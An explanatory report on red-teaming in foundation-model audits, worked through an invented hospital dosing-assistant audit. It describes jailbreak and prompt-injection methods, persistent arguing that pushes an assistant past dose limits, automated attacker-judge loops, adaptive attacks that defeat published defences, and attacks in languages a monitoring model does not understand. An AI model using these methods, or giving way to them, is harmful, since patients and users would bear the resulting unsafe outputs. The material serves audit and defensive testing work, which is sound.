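# Red-Teaming in Audits of Foundation Models: Finding Domain-Specific Limitations and Exploits, and What the Findings Prove

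## What audits and red-teaming are

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail, adjusting their approach based on what they see. An audit is broader. A qualified party gathers evidence about a system, or the company behind it, and reports whether claims about it are true or whether it meets a standard. Auditors of large AI models use red-teaming as one of several sources of evidence. A red team reports the failures it found, if any, and someone still has to work out what the findings prove.

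### Models and systems

The models in this report are *foundation models*, which developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) credits the term to Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of general material, which for a language model is mostly text from the internet. Then that developer or other companies adapt it to a particular job with a far smaller set of examples, or just with written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, calls much the same thing "general-purpose AI", and its examples include chatbots, image generators, robot controllers and predictors of protein structure.

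Users usually interact with a *system* rather than a model alone. The system combines the model with instructions, filters, tools and an interface. A pharmacy chain's chatbot, for example, might combine another company's model with the chain's own instructions, a filter that blocks certain topics and a connection to the stock database. Attackers target the weakest part of the system, whether or not it is AI. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, drawing on computer security, that a system can be vulnerable even if each of its parts is secure, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls. Test results for a model therefore do not establish how a system containing it will behave.

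### What makes something an audit

People often use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" interchangeably, which causes confusion when a company announces that its model has been audited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes between them and defines a fourth term, *verification*, as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of models, systems or the organisations that run them. An *assessment* involves verification, evaluation or both, and can be quite informal. An *audit* is a demanding kind of assessment, a systematic and evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It is meant to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate, that the organisation meets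 the applicable standards, or both.

Suppose a developer publishes a figure for how often its chatbot refuses dangerous requests. Measuring the refusals is evaluation, and checking whether the published figure is right is verification. This kind of work becomes an audit when a competent party does it within a defined scope, weighs the evidence and issues a conclusion that an insurer or regulator can rely on. Ideally, the auditor also states an assurance level, which is how much confidence readers can place in the conclusion.

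Under these definitions, red-teaming is a form of evaluation. It can also serve as verification, since a successful attack refutes a claim that the attack is impossible, but it does not amount to an audit. The *frontier AI auditing* that Brundage and colleagues advocate is narrower still. It requires a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information, and it applies to developers whose systems are at most a year behind the state of the art. An outsider who successfully attacks a public chatbot may have found a serious problem, but has not conducted this kind of audit.

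Mökander and colleagues also distinguish compliance audits from risk audits. A compliance audit compares an organisation or a system with an existing standard. A risk audit asks open-ended questions about how a system works, in order to find and control its risks. Red-teaming fits risk audits more naturally, because its value lies in finding failures that nobody had thought to write a rule about. It can also be used in a compliance audit, but only after someone has defined what counts as a breach.

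### Governance, model and application audits

An auditor also has to decide what to examine. Mökander and colleagues propose three layers, and they want independent auditors at each.

*Governance audits* examine the developer as an organisation. The auditors review how it manages risk and quality, document how it developed the model, and map who is responsible for what. They need the most access, to staff and internal documents as well as training data.

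*Model audits* examine the model itself, after its initial training and before anyone adapts it for a particular product. The auditors need to manipulate the model and inspect its training data, but they don't need the company's organisational records.

*Application audits* examine products built on the model. The review of function checks whether a product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended for the model. The review of impact assesses effects on users, groups and the environment, and it continues after release because products and their surroundings change. Sending inputs and reading the outputs is often enough for these audits.

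Each layer of auditing is supposed to inform the others. Model auditors record the model's limitations, application auditors check whether the product's designers took account of them, and the developer receives records of what went wrong in use. Governance auditors check that the developer has some procedure for acting on those records. The arrangement relies on companies' cooperation, which the proposal openly assumes.

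The model layer is particularly difficult to audit because a foundation model has no single intended use, and the same output can be fine in one setting and dangerous in another. Auditors of a radiology tool, by contrast, know what the tool is for, so they know what failure looks like. Mökander and colleagues describe two ways to address this problem. Auditors can examine properties that do not depend on use, such as whether the training data are complete and consistent, although large datasets are expensive and technically hard to interrogate. Or they can test the model on many plausible uses, weight the results and combine them, which Mökander and colleagues consider the more promising way to assess performance. However, the weights depend on a judgement about which uses matter, so two careful auditors could choose different ones.

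The proposal sets three conditions for choosing which properties to audit. A property should bear on a social or ethical risk, carry over predictably into the products that others build, and be measurable with existing tools. Four examples are performance, robustness, information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and truthfulness.

Robustness, in this scheme, is how well the model copes with unexpected prompts and unusual cases. It is on the list because a model without it may fail badly for people unlike those in its training data, and because it gives attackers an opening when it is missing. Nobody at the model stage can foresee every input that later users will send, so behaviour on strange input is one of the few properties that matter for almost any future product. Mökander and colleagues also warn that robustness has several competing measures, and they advise auditors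 to use more than one. One of these compares performance across different groups of people, which is very different from measuring resistance to attack.

### From war games to chatbots

The red in "red team" is the enemy's colour. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, begin their history in the Cold War, in the 1960s. The two accounts are compatible because the colours are older than the practice of red-teaming.

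Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had teams attack classified systems as outsiders would. In the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US military built up red-teaming as a remedy for groupthink and trained officers to challenge the assumptions in a plan. In the same period, security testers also began trying to get past locked doors and deceive staff. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

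This history left people with different ideas of what red-teaming is for. Sinha and colleagues think its defining feature is emulating adversaries. Majumdar and colleagues think that security specialists narrowed what was a broader habit of critical thinking, and that this broader practice should begin before anyone builds the product and include lawyers and managers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, says that existing practice mainly aims for coverage, meaning a full view of the ways a system could cause harm, and that the discipline still lacks a coherent theoretical foundation.

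A red team that imitates an attacker can stop once it reaches the attacker's goal, but one that wants coverage has to keep testing, including for harms that no attacker would bother to cause.

The US *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued in October of that year, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. The flaws could be harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, or risks of misuse. Under the definition, dedicated teams using adversarial methods would do the work "most often", but not always. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out, the definition did not necessarily require adversarial attacks, so it covered more than security specialists usually mean by the term. It also did not specify whom the testers should imitate, what counts as a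 failure or when they may stop.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the definition is no longer in force, but red-teaming remains part of US policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, companies that participate in a voluntary framework set up by a later order may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results.

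A workshop that RAND Europe helped to organise in September 2023 found that people were already using the term "red-teaming" loosely, which is partly why the practice is criticised as "security theater". *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reported that the workshop's participants saw red-teaming as one tool for managing risk and "not a governance mechanism in itself". They thought it was useful for assessing known risks but weak on unknown or slow-building ones. For an auditor, it is more useful to define red-teaming narrowly, as adversarial testing that adapts to the system in order to make it fail.

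### Benchmarks, penetration tests and uplift studies

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so different models' scores can be compared. Verma and colleagues compare running a benchmark to running existing tests on a program, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. Red-teaming results are harder to compare. Even the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved, depends on who was attacking and how hard they tried. But benchmarks can miss weaknesses. Mökander and colleagues caution that a model can score well on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions across 38 subject areas, and still be untruthful in a specialised field.

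A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into software or a network. It typically finds an isolated mistake, such as a badly set permission, which engineers can often fix with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models, by contrast, have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied images that fool image classifiers, with little progress in making the classifiers robust. An AI red team may also report failures that involve no break-in, such as a harmful answer to an ordinary question from a user who logged in normally. The two kinds of work overlap when a system has tools and databases attached, and a red team that ignores the ordinary software misses part of the target. Even so, the specialists have worked separately. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on their computer-security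 counterparts, in which no security team reported exploiting an AI component.

A *human uplift study* measures what people can do with a model's help. Researchers give the same task to two groups, one with the model and one with ordinary resources such as a search engine, and compare how far each gets. A red team can extract a page of dangerous chemistry from a model without showing that the page would help anyone. Verma and colleagues suggest that testers sometimes need to count only the harm a model adds beyond what a web search would supply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Successful jailbreaks alone would not have shown whether the models provided that uplift.

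### A hard case

A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Suppose an auditor has a file of 500 jailbreak prompts. A script sends each one to the model, and a second program marks the answers and reports the result as a percentage. This test can be mistaken for red-teaming because every prompt in the file is hostile.

A script that runs through a fixed file of hostile prompts would easily have qualified as red-teaming under the 2023 order, because it is a structured effort to find flaws. But it imitates an adversary poorly, because an attacker whose prompt fails tries something else, while the script moves on to the next line. In the software analogy, the file is a set of existing tests. The best name for it is a benchmark with hostile questions. One example is AdvGLUE, which Mökander and colleagues recommend to model auditors. It scores language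 models on their vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

The script would be red-teaming, even without human involvement, if it read each refusal, rewrote the prompt and tried again. The prompts in the file may have come from red-teaming, if people wrote them by trial and error against an earlier model. Rerunning them can show whether an old weakness has come back, and it can verify a narrow claim such as "the new version refuses these 500 prompts". It gives little support to the much broader claim that the new version resists jailbreaks.

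### What the testing looks for

Auditors use red teams to investigate three things. *Robustness* is how reliably a model behaves as its developer requires when it receives unusual or hostile input, such as a forbidden request that a user has rephrased or broken into smaller steps. A *domain-specific limitation* is a failure that matters in a particular field and often takes knowledge of that field to recognise. For example, an invented precedent that would be harmless in a novel could do a great deal of harm in a court filing. An *exploit* is a repeatable way for an attacker to take advantage of a weakness, so a failure that nobody can reproduce does not qualify.

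## How red-teaming is carried out within an audit

In *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, divides red-teaming into four phases: planning, running the attacks, analysing the results and acting on them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI uses outside experts to test its models. Both accounts mostly concern companies looking for problems in their own products. Unlike those companies, an auditor must also settle beforehand which claim is being tested and hear the company's objections afterwards.

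An invented example can illustrate all the steps. A company sells an assistant that nurses and doctors use to look up drug doses. It runs on another company's foundation model and has access to their hospital's list of approved drugs and dose limits. The seller claims that the assistant does not give dangerous doses. A hospital considering buying it hires an auditor to find out whether that is true.

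### The claim, the threat model and the criterion

The company's claim covers every drug, every patient and every way of asking. Testing could disprove it by finding one dangerous dose, but could never prove it. So the auditor writes down a narrower claim to test: when hospital staff ask about any of 40 high-risk drugs, the version due for release does not recommend a dangerous dose, even if the question contains a mistake or the user is trying to get round the safeguards. Pharmacists can check 40 drugs by hand. The final report must address both claims, because the company will keep using the broad one in its brochure.

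The company would rather have the auditor check its model's score on 500 exam-style dosing questions. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be free to choose their own measures and criteria for failure, and to change the scope if something important turns up during the audit. This auditor looks at the 500 questions as only one part of the audit.

Next, the auditor defines the threat model. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In the hospital, the risk is a harmful dose, and the patient bears it. The auditor lists three people who might cause it: a tired nurse who mistypes something, a staff member who keeps pushing the assistant to approve an unsafe dose, and an outsider who plants false instructions in a document that the assistant reads. The auditor leaves out anyone who can edit the hospital's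 drug list directly, since that person could do the same damage without the assistant.

The nurse belongs on the list even though she means no harm. Ofcom found that red teams commonly test ordinary use as well as deliberate misuse and attempts to bypass filters.

The auditor then fixes the success criterion, drafted by two pharmacists, before anyone has seen an output. The red team succeeds if the assistant recommends a dose above the hospital's limit for the patient described, or one too low to treat a life-threatening condition. A dangerous dose counts even if it comes with a warning, because people in a hurry skip warnings. The assistant does not fail by asking for the patient's weight or refusing to answer, but testers record refusals because an assistant that refused every question would otherwise pass with a perfect score.

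Writing this down early helps stop auditors from deciding, after a month of testing, that a borderline answer was what they had been looking for, or that it never mattered. Brundage and colleagues suggest registering the questions, measures and criteria in advance, as scientists do with experiments. Ofcom also advises setting a threshold beyond which a model counts as unsafe. Here the threshold is one confirmed failure on any of the 40 drugs.

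### Testers and campaigns

Ofcom describes three kinds of tester: generalists such as software testers and hackers, specialists in the harm, and engineers who can automate parts of the work. The hospital's auditor recruits two pharmacists who did not write the criterion, two nurses, an emergency doctor, and two people who are good at jailbreaks. Expertise in AI may matter less than one would expect. When the social media company Snap offered hackers a bounty for each weakness they found in its AI features, a member of its safety team was surprised at how many knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

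The right mix of priorities depends on the product. For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

Someone also has to decide which version to test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing an early version without safeguards can show what a model is capable of, but the results may be out of date by release. A version with all its safeguards is closer to what people will use. The hospital's claim is about the assistant, so the auditor asks for the release version with its instructions, filter and drug list in place.

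OpenAI gives its testers a description of the product and its known limits, the risks to concentrate on, and directions for recording what they find. The instructions are loose for exploratory work, but for structured work OpenAI may specify the subjects, the threat models and the format of the results. A typical record contains the whole exchange, the type of problem, a risk rating and the tester's reasons for it. The hospital's auditor also asks for the failed attempts, because without them nobody can later tell how hard the team tried.

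The auditor runs two campaigns, and the teams do not share notes. In the first, the clinicians use the assistant's normal interface for two weeks. On the third day, a nurse asks about a dose for a baby and accidentally types the weight as 80 kilograms instead of 8. The assistant calculates a dose ten times too large and doesn't comment on the weight. She spends the rest of the afternoon deliberately repeating the mistake with other drugs and ages, which is the adaptive part of red-teaming.

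In the second campaign, the two jailbreak specialists spend a week using a program that rewrites each failed attempt and tries again. They find that the assistant sometimes abandons a dose limit if the user argues long enough.

### From outputs to findings

The two campaigns produce thousands of outputs to judge. Human reviewers get tired, and one of Ofcom's interviewees said that red-teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. Programs also make errors, and one developer told Ofcom that its classifiers had mistaken pictures of belly buttons for sexual content. The hospital's auditor uses both people and a program. The program flags 90 outputs that might break the criterion, and the two pharmacists who wrote the criterion judge them separately, without knowing which campaign each output came from. They also read a random sample of the outputs the program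 didn't flag, to check for any it missed.

The two pharmacists agree that 52 of the 90 outputs are dangerous and 30 are not. A third pharmacist reviews the other eight and judges three dangerous, bringing the total to 55. The auditor sorts these by cause and finds only four distinct failures, since many of the outputs repeat the failure involving the baby's weight with a different drug.

OpenAI has often faced a different difficulty at this stage, because it was unclear whether any company policy covered an output. When red-teamers tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could hold spoken conversations, it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This could help with fraud, and it was also not how the product was meant to sound. Ahmad and colleagues report that the company used the red-teaming data to develop safeguards and tests that detect departures from the approved voices. An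 auditor with a fixed criterion will face this uncertainty less often, but should still record failures that fall outside the criterion.

Then the auditor tries to reproduce the four failures. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a colleague who did not find the failures tries to reproduce each one 20 times in fresh conversations. The error with the baby's weight recurs 14 times, and the long argument works 5 times. The model gives a cancer drug dose above the listed limit all 20 times. The fourth failure never recurs, so it does not become a finding, but it stays in the log because an error that happens once could harm a patient.

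### The developer's response, the retest and the report

Brundage and colleagues want audits to include set points when companies can correct facts, add evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would record the objections and how they were resolved, so that readers can tell whether the company corrected an error or merely applied pressure. Disputes the two sides can't settle would go to something like arbitration.

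In the hospital case, the company accepts the finding about the baby's weight but objects to the one about long arguments, arguing that no nurse would send 25 messages to get a dose approved. The auditor keeps the finding because the threat model included a persistent user, but notes how long the attack took. This objection is common. An expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on weaknesses that take more than about 20 exchanges to expose, because ordinary users don't behave that way.

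The company is right about the cancer drug. The hospital's list was out of date, and a newer specialist protocol allows the higher dose. The pharmacists agree, and the auditor withdraws the finding, leaving two. The report will mention the withdrawal.

A company can respond to findings by retraining the model, changing its filters or testing further. This one adds a check that a patient's age and weight are compatible. The nurse's original question now gets a sensible reply 20 times out of 20. But when she enters a weight in pounds, the old error comes back, so the company revises the check and the testers start again. They also ask about a teenager who really is very heavy, to make sure the check hasn't made the assistant useless for him. The company decides not to fix the long-argument failure.

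Retesting is worthwhile because announced fixes don't always work. In 2023 the news-rating company NewsGuard retested chatbots from OpenAI and Google after both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards. According to Ofcom, the chatbots produced false narratives at the same rate as five months earlier.

Findings can also become permanent tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red-teamers and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A language model passed requests to the image generator, and a classifier checked whether that model had refused or sufficiently rewritten the prompts that broke policy. The hospital could do the same with mistyped weights and rerun the set as a low-effort benchmark after each update.

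Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit report give the scope and any exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommendations. The hospital's report concludes that the company's broad claim was false of the version first tested. The narrower claim is still false of the revised version, because a determined user can persuade the assistant to go past a limit. Testers found no remaining failures involving ordinary mistakes on the 40 drugs in four weeks of work, including the retest. The hospital can decide whether this result is good enough for its wards.

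### People, time and money

Ofcom also worked through an invented case and estimated the labour involved. A large social media service used mostly by children wants to add a chatbot, and tests whether it will produce content that promotes eating disorders. The team writes attack prompts by hand, uses a language model to turn them into 10,000 variations, and finds that the chatbot is especially prone to producing distressing images and especially vulnerable to role play. The exercise takes 12 people and 143 person-days, with 43 days for planning, 55 for running the attacks, 30 for analysis and 15 for the report. Planning, analysis and reporting therefore take up well over half of the work. The estimate excludes computing and the cost of fixing any problems, and assumes the service has never done this before.

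Real figures are scarce and by now rather old. The regulator found in 2024 that no firm published its full costs, but it gathered what it could:

| Developer | What it tested | Testers | Time and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 50 experts | 10 to 40 hours each over six months, at about $100 an hour |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 350 people, about 20 of them in an internal team | No figures |
| Anthropic | Unnamed in-house language models | 324 crowdworkers | Eight months, at $15 to $20 an hour |

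If the figures for GPT-4 are right, the experts together worked between 500 and 2,000 hours and earned between $50,000 and $200,000. These totals exclude OpenAI's own staff. Ahmad and colleagues concede that this form of red-teaming is expensive and that smaller organisations may not be able to do it at scale, but they give no costs.

Outside evaluators often get much less than six months. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. That is hardly enough time to find a failure, reproduce it, get the developer's response and test a fix.

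### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much work supports its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* for audits of the most advanced developers. A high level doesn't necessarily mean a favorable conclusion, since an auditor could in principle report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Role of red-teaming | Example of a conclusion |
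|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Limited probing of the system's boundaries | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Targeted work beyond the standard probes | The auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| 3, high | Several years | Not among the listed methods | Computing records show no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
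| 4, very high | Continuous | Attacks on the verification mechanisms themselves | Hardware checks and secure logs confirm that the company kept to a computing limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

At level 1, the auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, do some red-teaming, read documents and interview key staff. They accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it. They can catch dangerous capabilities that standard testing reveals, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They cannot detect capabilities that only sophisticated testing would reveal, practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems or training runs, or deliberate concealment. The proposal's cost estimate is $300,000 to $600,000, with "very high uncertainty".

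The audit of the company that sells one hospital assistant would be at about level 1, although the levels were not made for such a company. The auditor had a few weeks and relied on the company's word that the version under test was the one it would install. If the company had been hiding another hospital's complaints about overdoses, the red team would never have known. These limits weaken the statement that no other such errors turned up, but not the finding about the baby's weight, which anyone with access to that version can reproduce.

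Level 2 auditors check that the tested system is the one in use, and rely on direct evidence more than on the company's statements. They aim their red-teaming at particular weaknesses, which they can choose better because they have seen internal documents, log samples and records of past incidents. The audit costs around $1 million or more, and can still miss problems in systems the auditors did not sample.

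At level 3 the emphasis moves to continuous monitoring, access to all of the company's models, and the authority to investigate anything. The proposal does not list red-teaming among the methods, but auditors could presumably do some during the periodic "technical deep-dives" it includes.

At level 4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues envision this level for uses such as checking compliance with a future agreement between the United States and China. The auditors rely on tamper-evident logs and on hardware that can prove what it has been running, so the red team attacks those, for example by trying to hide a training run from the logs, rather than trying to make a chatbot misbehave. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4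 infeasible. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

### What outside assessors are there to do

Companies may use the word "independent" in announcements to describe quite different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, sorts these jobs into three functions in its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

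In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or check whether the results support the conclusion that the model is safe. An assessor who reruns the hospital company's 500 dosing questions can find a scoring error, or a result that depends on the exact wording of a question. Rerunning them would not have exposed the problem with the mistyped weight unless one of the questions included a mistyped weight.

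For *robustness*, outsiders use their own methods, including adversarial testing, to check whether the developer's conclusions hold up. The Frontier Model Forum says that the results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even expert teams may miss new methods of attack. It suggests that testers concentrate on sophisticated attackers if only a few customers will have a model, and that if millions will, they also find out what unskilled people can do through persistence.

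*Supplementation* means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff. If the hospital company hired a children's pharmacist to help design its internal tests, the tests would probably improve, but nobody outside the company would have judged the assistant. OpenAI's external red-teaming seems to combine supplementation with robustness. OpenAI brings in specialists it lacks and lets them explore, but it decides what their findings mean for the release, whereas in an audit the auditor makes that decision.

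### What law and policy require in late 2026

The clearest legal duty to red-team is in Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU's market or society. These developers must evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. The clause does not set a number of hours or a pass mark, or require outsiders to do the testing.

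The duty has applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission could not enforce it until a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI.

Companies can meet the duty by following an optional code of practice. Under the European Union's rules, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers models and not AI systems, generally expects companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, explains that companies must evaluate each risk they identify, and lists red-teaming as one way to do so, along with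 benchmarks and human uplift studies. Article 55 still requires companies that sign the code to do some kind of adversarial testing, whichever evaluation methods they choose.

An appendix to the code requires testers to work hard enough to avoid underestimating the model and to use methods that match the abilities of the people likely to misuse it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). In effect, testers need a threat model. If the likely attacker is a skilled criminal with months to spare, an afternoon of simple prompts would not meet the requirement. The code also says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access and time, which Charnock and colleagues criticise for leaving companies to guess what that means.

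The hospital company has no duty under Article 55 unless it also develops a model of this class, and the European Commission says only a few companies do. The hospital company's assistant might count as a high-risk AI system under another part of the Act, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the obligations for those systems.

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 55. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can give it access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order provides for classified benchmarks of what models can do in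 cyberattacks and defence. It does not require red-teaming, and it states that its section on model releases does not authorise compulsory licensing. Government testers could use the 30 days for red-teaming, but developers can decline to take part.

The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that California and New York had passed laws on frontier models. At the time, a bipartisan draft in Congress would have temporarily overridden certain state AI laws. Brundage and colleagues name California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the rules that an auditor could check a company against, but they found few substantive standards in existing regulation anywhere. Companies generally must have safety and security policies, but how detailed or demanding these must be varies by jurisdiction. If a company's policy promises that experts will attack each model before release, an auditor can check whether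 they did, and how well. But a company whose policy promises little can comply with it even if nobody has seriously tried to break its model.

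## Testing robustness under attack

The hospital's dosing assistant gave in when a user argued with it for long enough, but it might still answer every polite question about the same drug correctly, however the nurse words it. Both behaviors concern robustness, so an auditor who reports only that the assistant is or isn't "robust" tells the hospital very little.

### Three senses of robustness

A model can be robust to unusual or hostile input in three senses. *Stability under rewording* means that its answer stays the same when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a typo or a different word order. *Performance on unfamiliar input* means that it performs well on cases unlike those the developer trained and tested it for, such as a rare disease or a language with little text online. *Resistance to attack* means that its behaviour holds up against someone who is trying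 to break it and who adapts each attempt to the results of earlier ones.

A system can have one of these without the others. Imagine two more dosing assistants. The first only looks up the drug and the patient's weight in a table. Users can't persuade it to exceed a limit, because it doesn't process arguments, but it fails if the nurse misspells the drug or asks about one that isn't in the table. The second runs on a leading foundation model. It recognizes the misspelled drug and responds sensibly about a drug approved last month, but after 25 messages from a determined doctor it agrees to triple the dose. Stability doesn't guarantee correctness, since an assistant can give the same wrong dose in reply to 20 versions of a question.

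Attackers can also exploit unfamiliar input. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, was vulnerable to attacks in languages that had little training text and that its safety training had not covered. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that a more capable system may even be easier to attack if the attacker can talk to it in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

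Stability under rewording is the easiest kind of robustness to test because it requires no attacker. Suppose an auditor writes five versions of each of 100 dosing questions, with different wording and occasional typos, and the assistant answers 485 of the 500 versions (97%) correctly. The 15 wrong answers could come from three questions that it gets wrong every time, or from 15 questions that it gets wrong once each. In the second case, it answers all five versions correctly for only 85 of the 100 questions.

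A hospital needs to know how many questions its AI assistant answers correctly however they are worded, because nurses ask in their own words and can't tell which wording will get a wrong answer. If the seller claims that the assistant is safe for every wording, the auditor should count a question as passed only if the assistant answers every version of it correctly.

### Human, automated and mixed red teams

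Resistance to attack is harder to measure because the result depends on the attacker as well as the system. People are good at conversation and at noticing when a reply is slightly off. In older research that Purpura and colleagues review, human panels were much better than the automated methods of the time at attacks spread over several messages. Skilled attackers can come from unexpected backgrounds. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on the original Arena, Gray Swan's public red-teaming platform, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

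Human testers also know how others will use the product. A jailbreak specialist would probably not have thought of typing a baby's weight as 80 kilograms. But human testers are expensive, and adding more of them doesn't always add variety. Purpura and colleagues note that crowdworkers tend to write much the same prompt over and over with a different ending.

Automated red-teaming usually runs as a loop. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt and sends it to the system under test. A judge, often another language model, scores the reply. The attacker uses the score to rewrite the prompt and tries again, until it succeeds or uses up its budget. An attacker with access to the model's internal parameters can also calculate which changes to a prompt would make the model more likely to comply. The resulting text is often gibberish, and filters that look for improbable text commonly block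 it. However, some of these attacks have also worked on models whose parameters the attacker couldn't access.

Programs can search for exploits on a scale no human team could match. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated jailbreak discovery for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, according to the news site Forkast. That equals one Nvidia A100 chip running for about 80 years.

The judge is the weak point of the loop. If it fails to recognize that a tenfold dose of a drug can kill, it marks the answer as harmless, and the attacker moves on from what may be the system's most dangerous flaw. More computing power won't fix this. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, warn that automated attackers overlook harms specific to a field and may share the blind spots of the models they test.

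Park and colleagues also asked 71 people to audit a conversational shopping assistant, each both with and without AI help. In the assisted version, one AI agent suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. The person decided what to send, what counted as a failure and what to submit. The average attack success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks.

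Some of the program's suggestions narrowed what people tried next, and the auditors often accepted the failures it flagged and the reports it drafted with little change. This undermines the purpose of including people, which was to supply judgement. An auditor who uses a mixed team could have the human testers judge a sample of outputs before they see the program's verdicts, then compare their judgements with the program's.

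In the second part of the study, four people who work on responsible AI in industry reviewed the audit records. They wanted to know what the testers had covered and whether a successful attack could be repeated after a fix. They also treated the auditing agents as systems that need their own testing and maintenance, which adds to the cost.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks tends to make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose the file of 500 jailbreak prompts from earlier uses only five tricks, with 100 prompts for each. In January, 60% of the prompts work. The developer then trains the model to recognise the five tricks, and by March none of the prompts work. The model is now better protected against attackers who rely on those tricks, but a sixth trick may work as well in March as it did in January, and testing with the same 500 prompts can't detect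 this.

A defence can do well on a published test set and still fail against a real attacker, even if the developer hasn't cheated. Developers build defences against the attacks they know about, including those in published test sets. A real attacker studies the defence and works out what it fails to cover. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed that attacks adapted to each of a dozen published defences could defeat most of them, including many that had originally looked almost unbreakable.

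The gap also appears in tests of recent models. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran four families of automated attack against both models, using 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks. They blocked nearly all of the static ones, which disguise a request in a preset way, so a tester who used only those would have found almost no weaknesses. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted after each failure.

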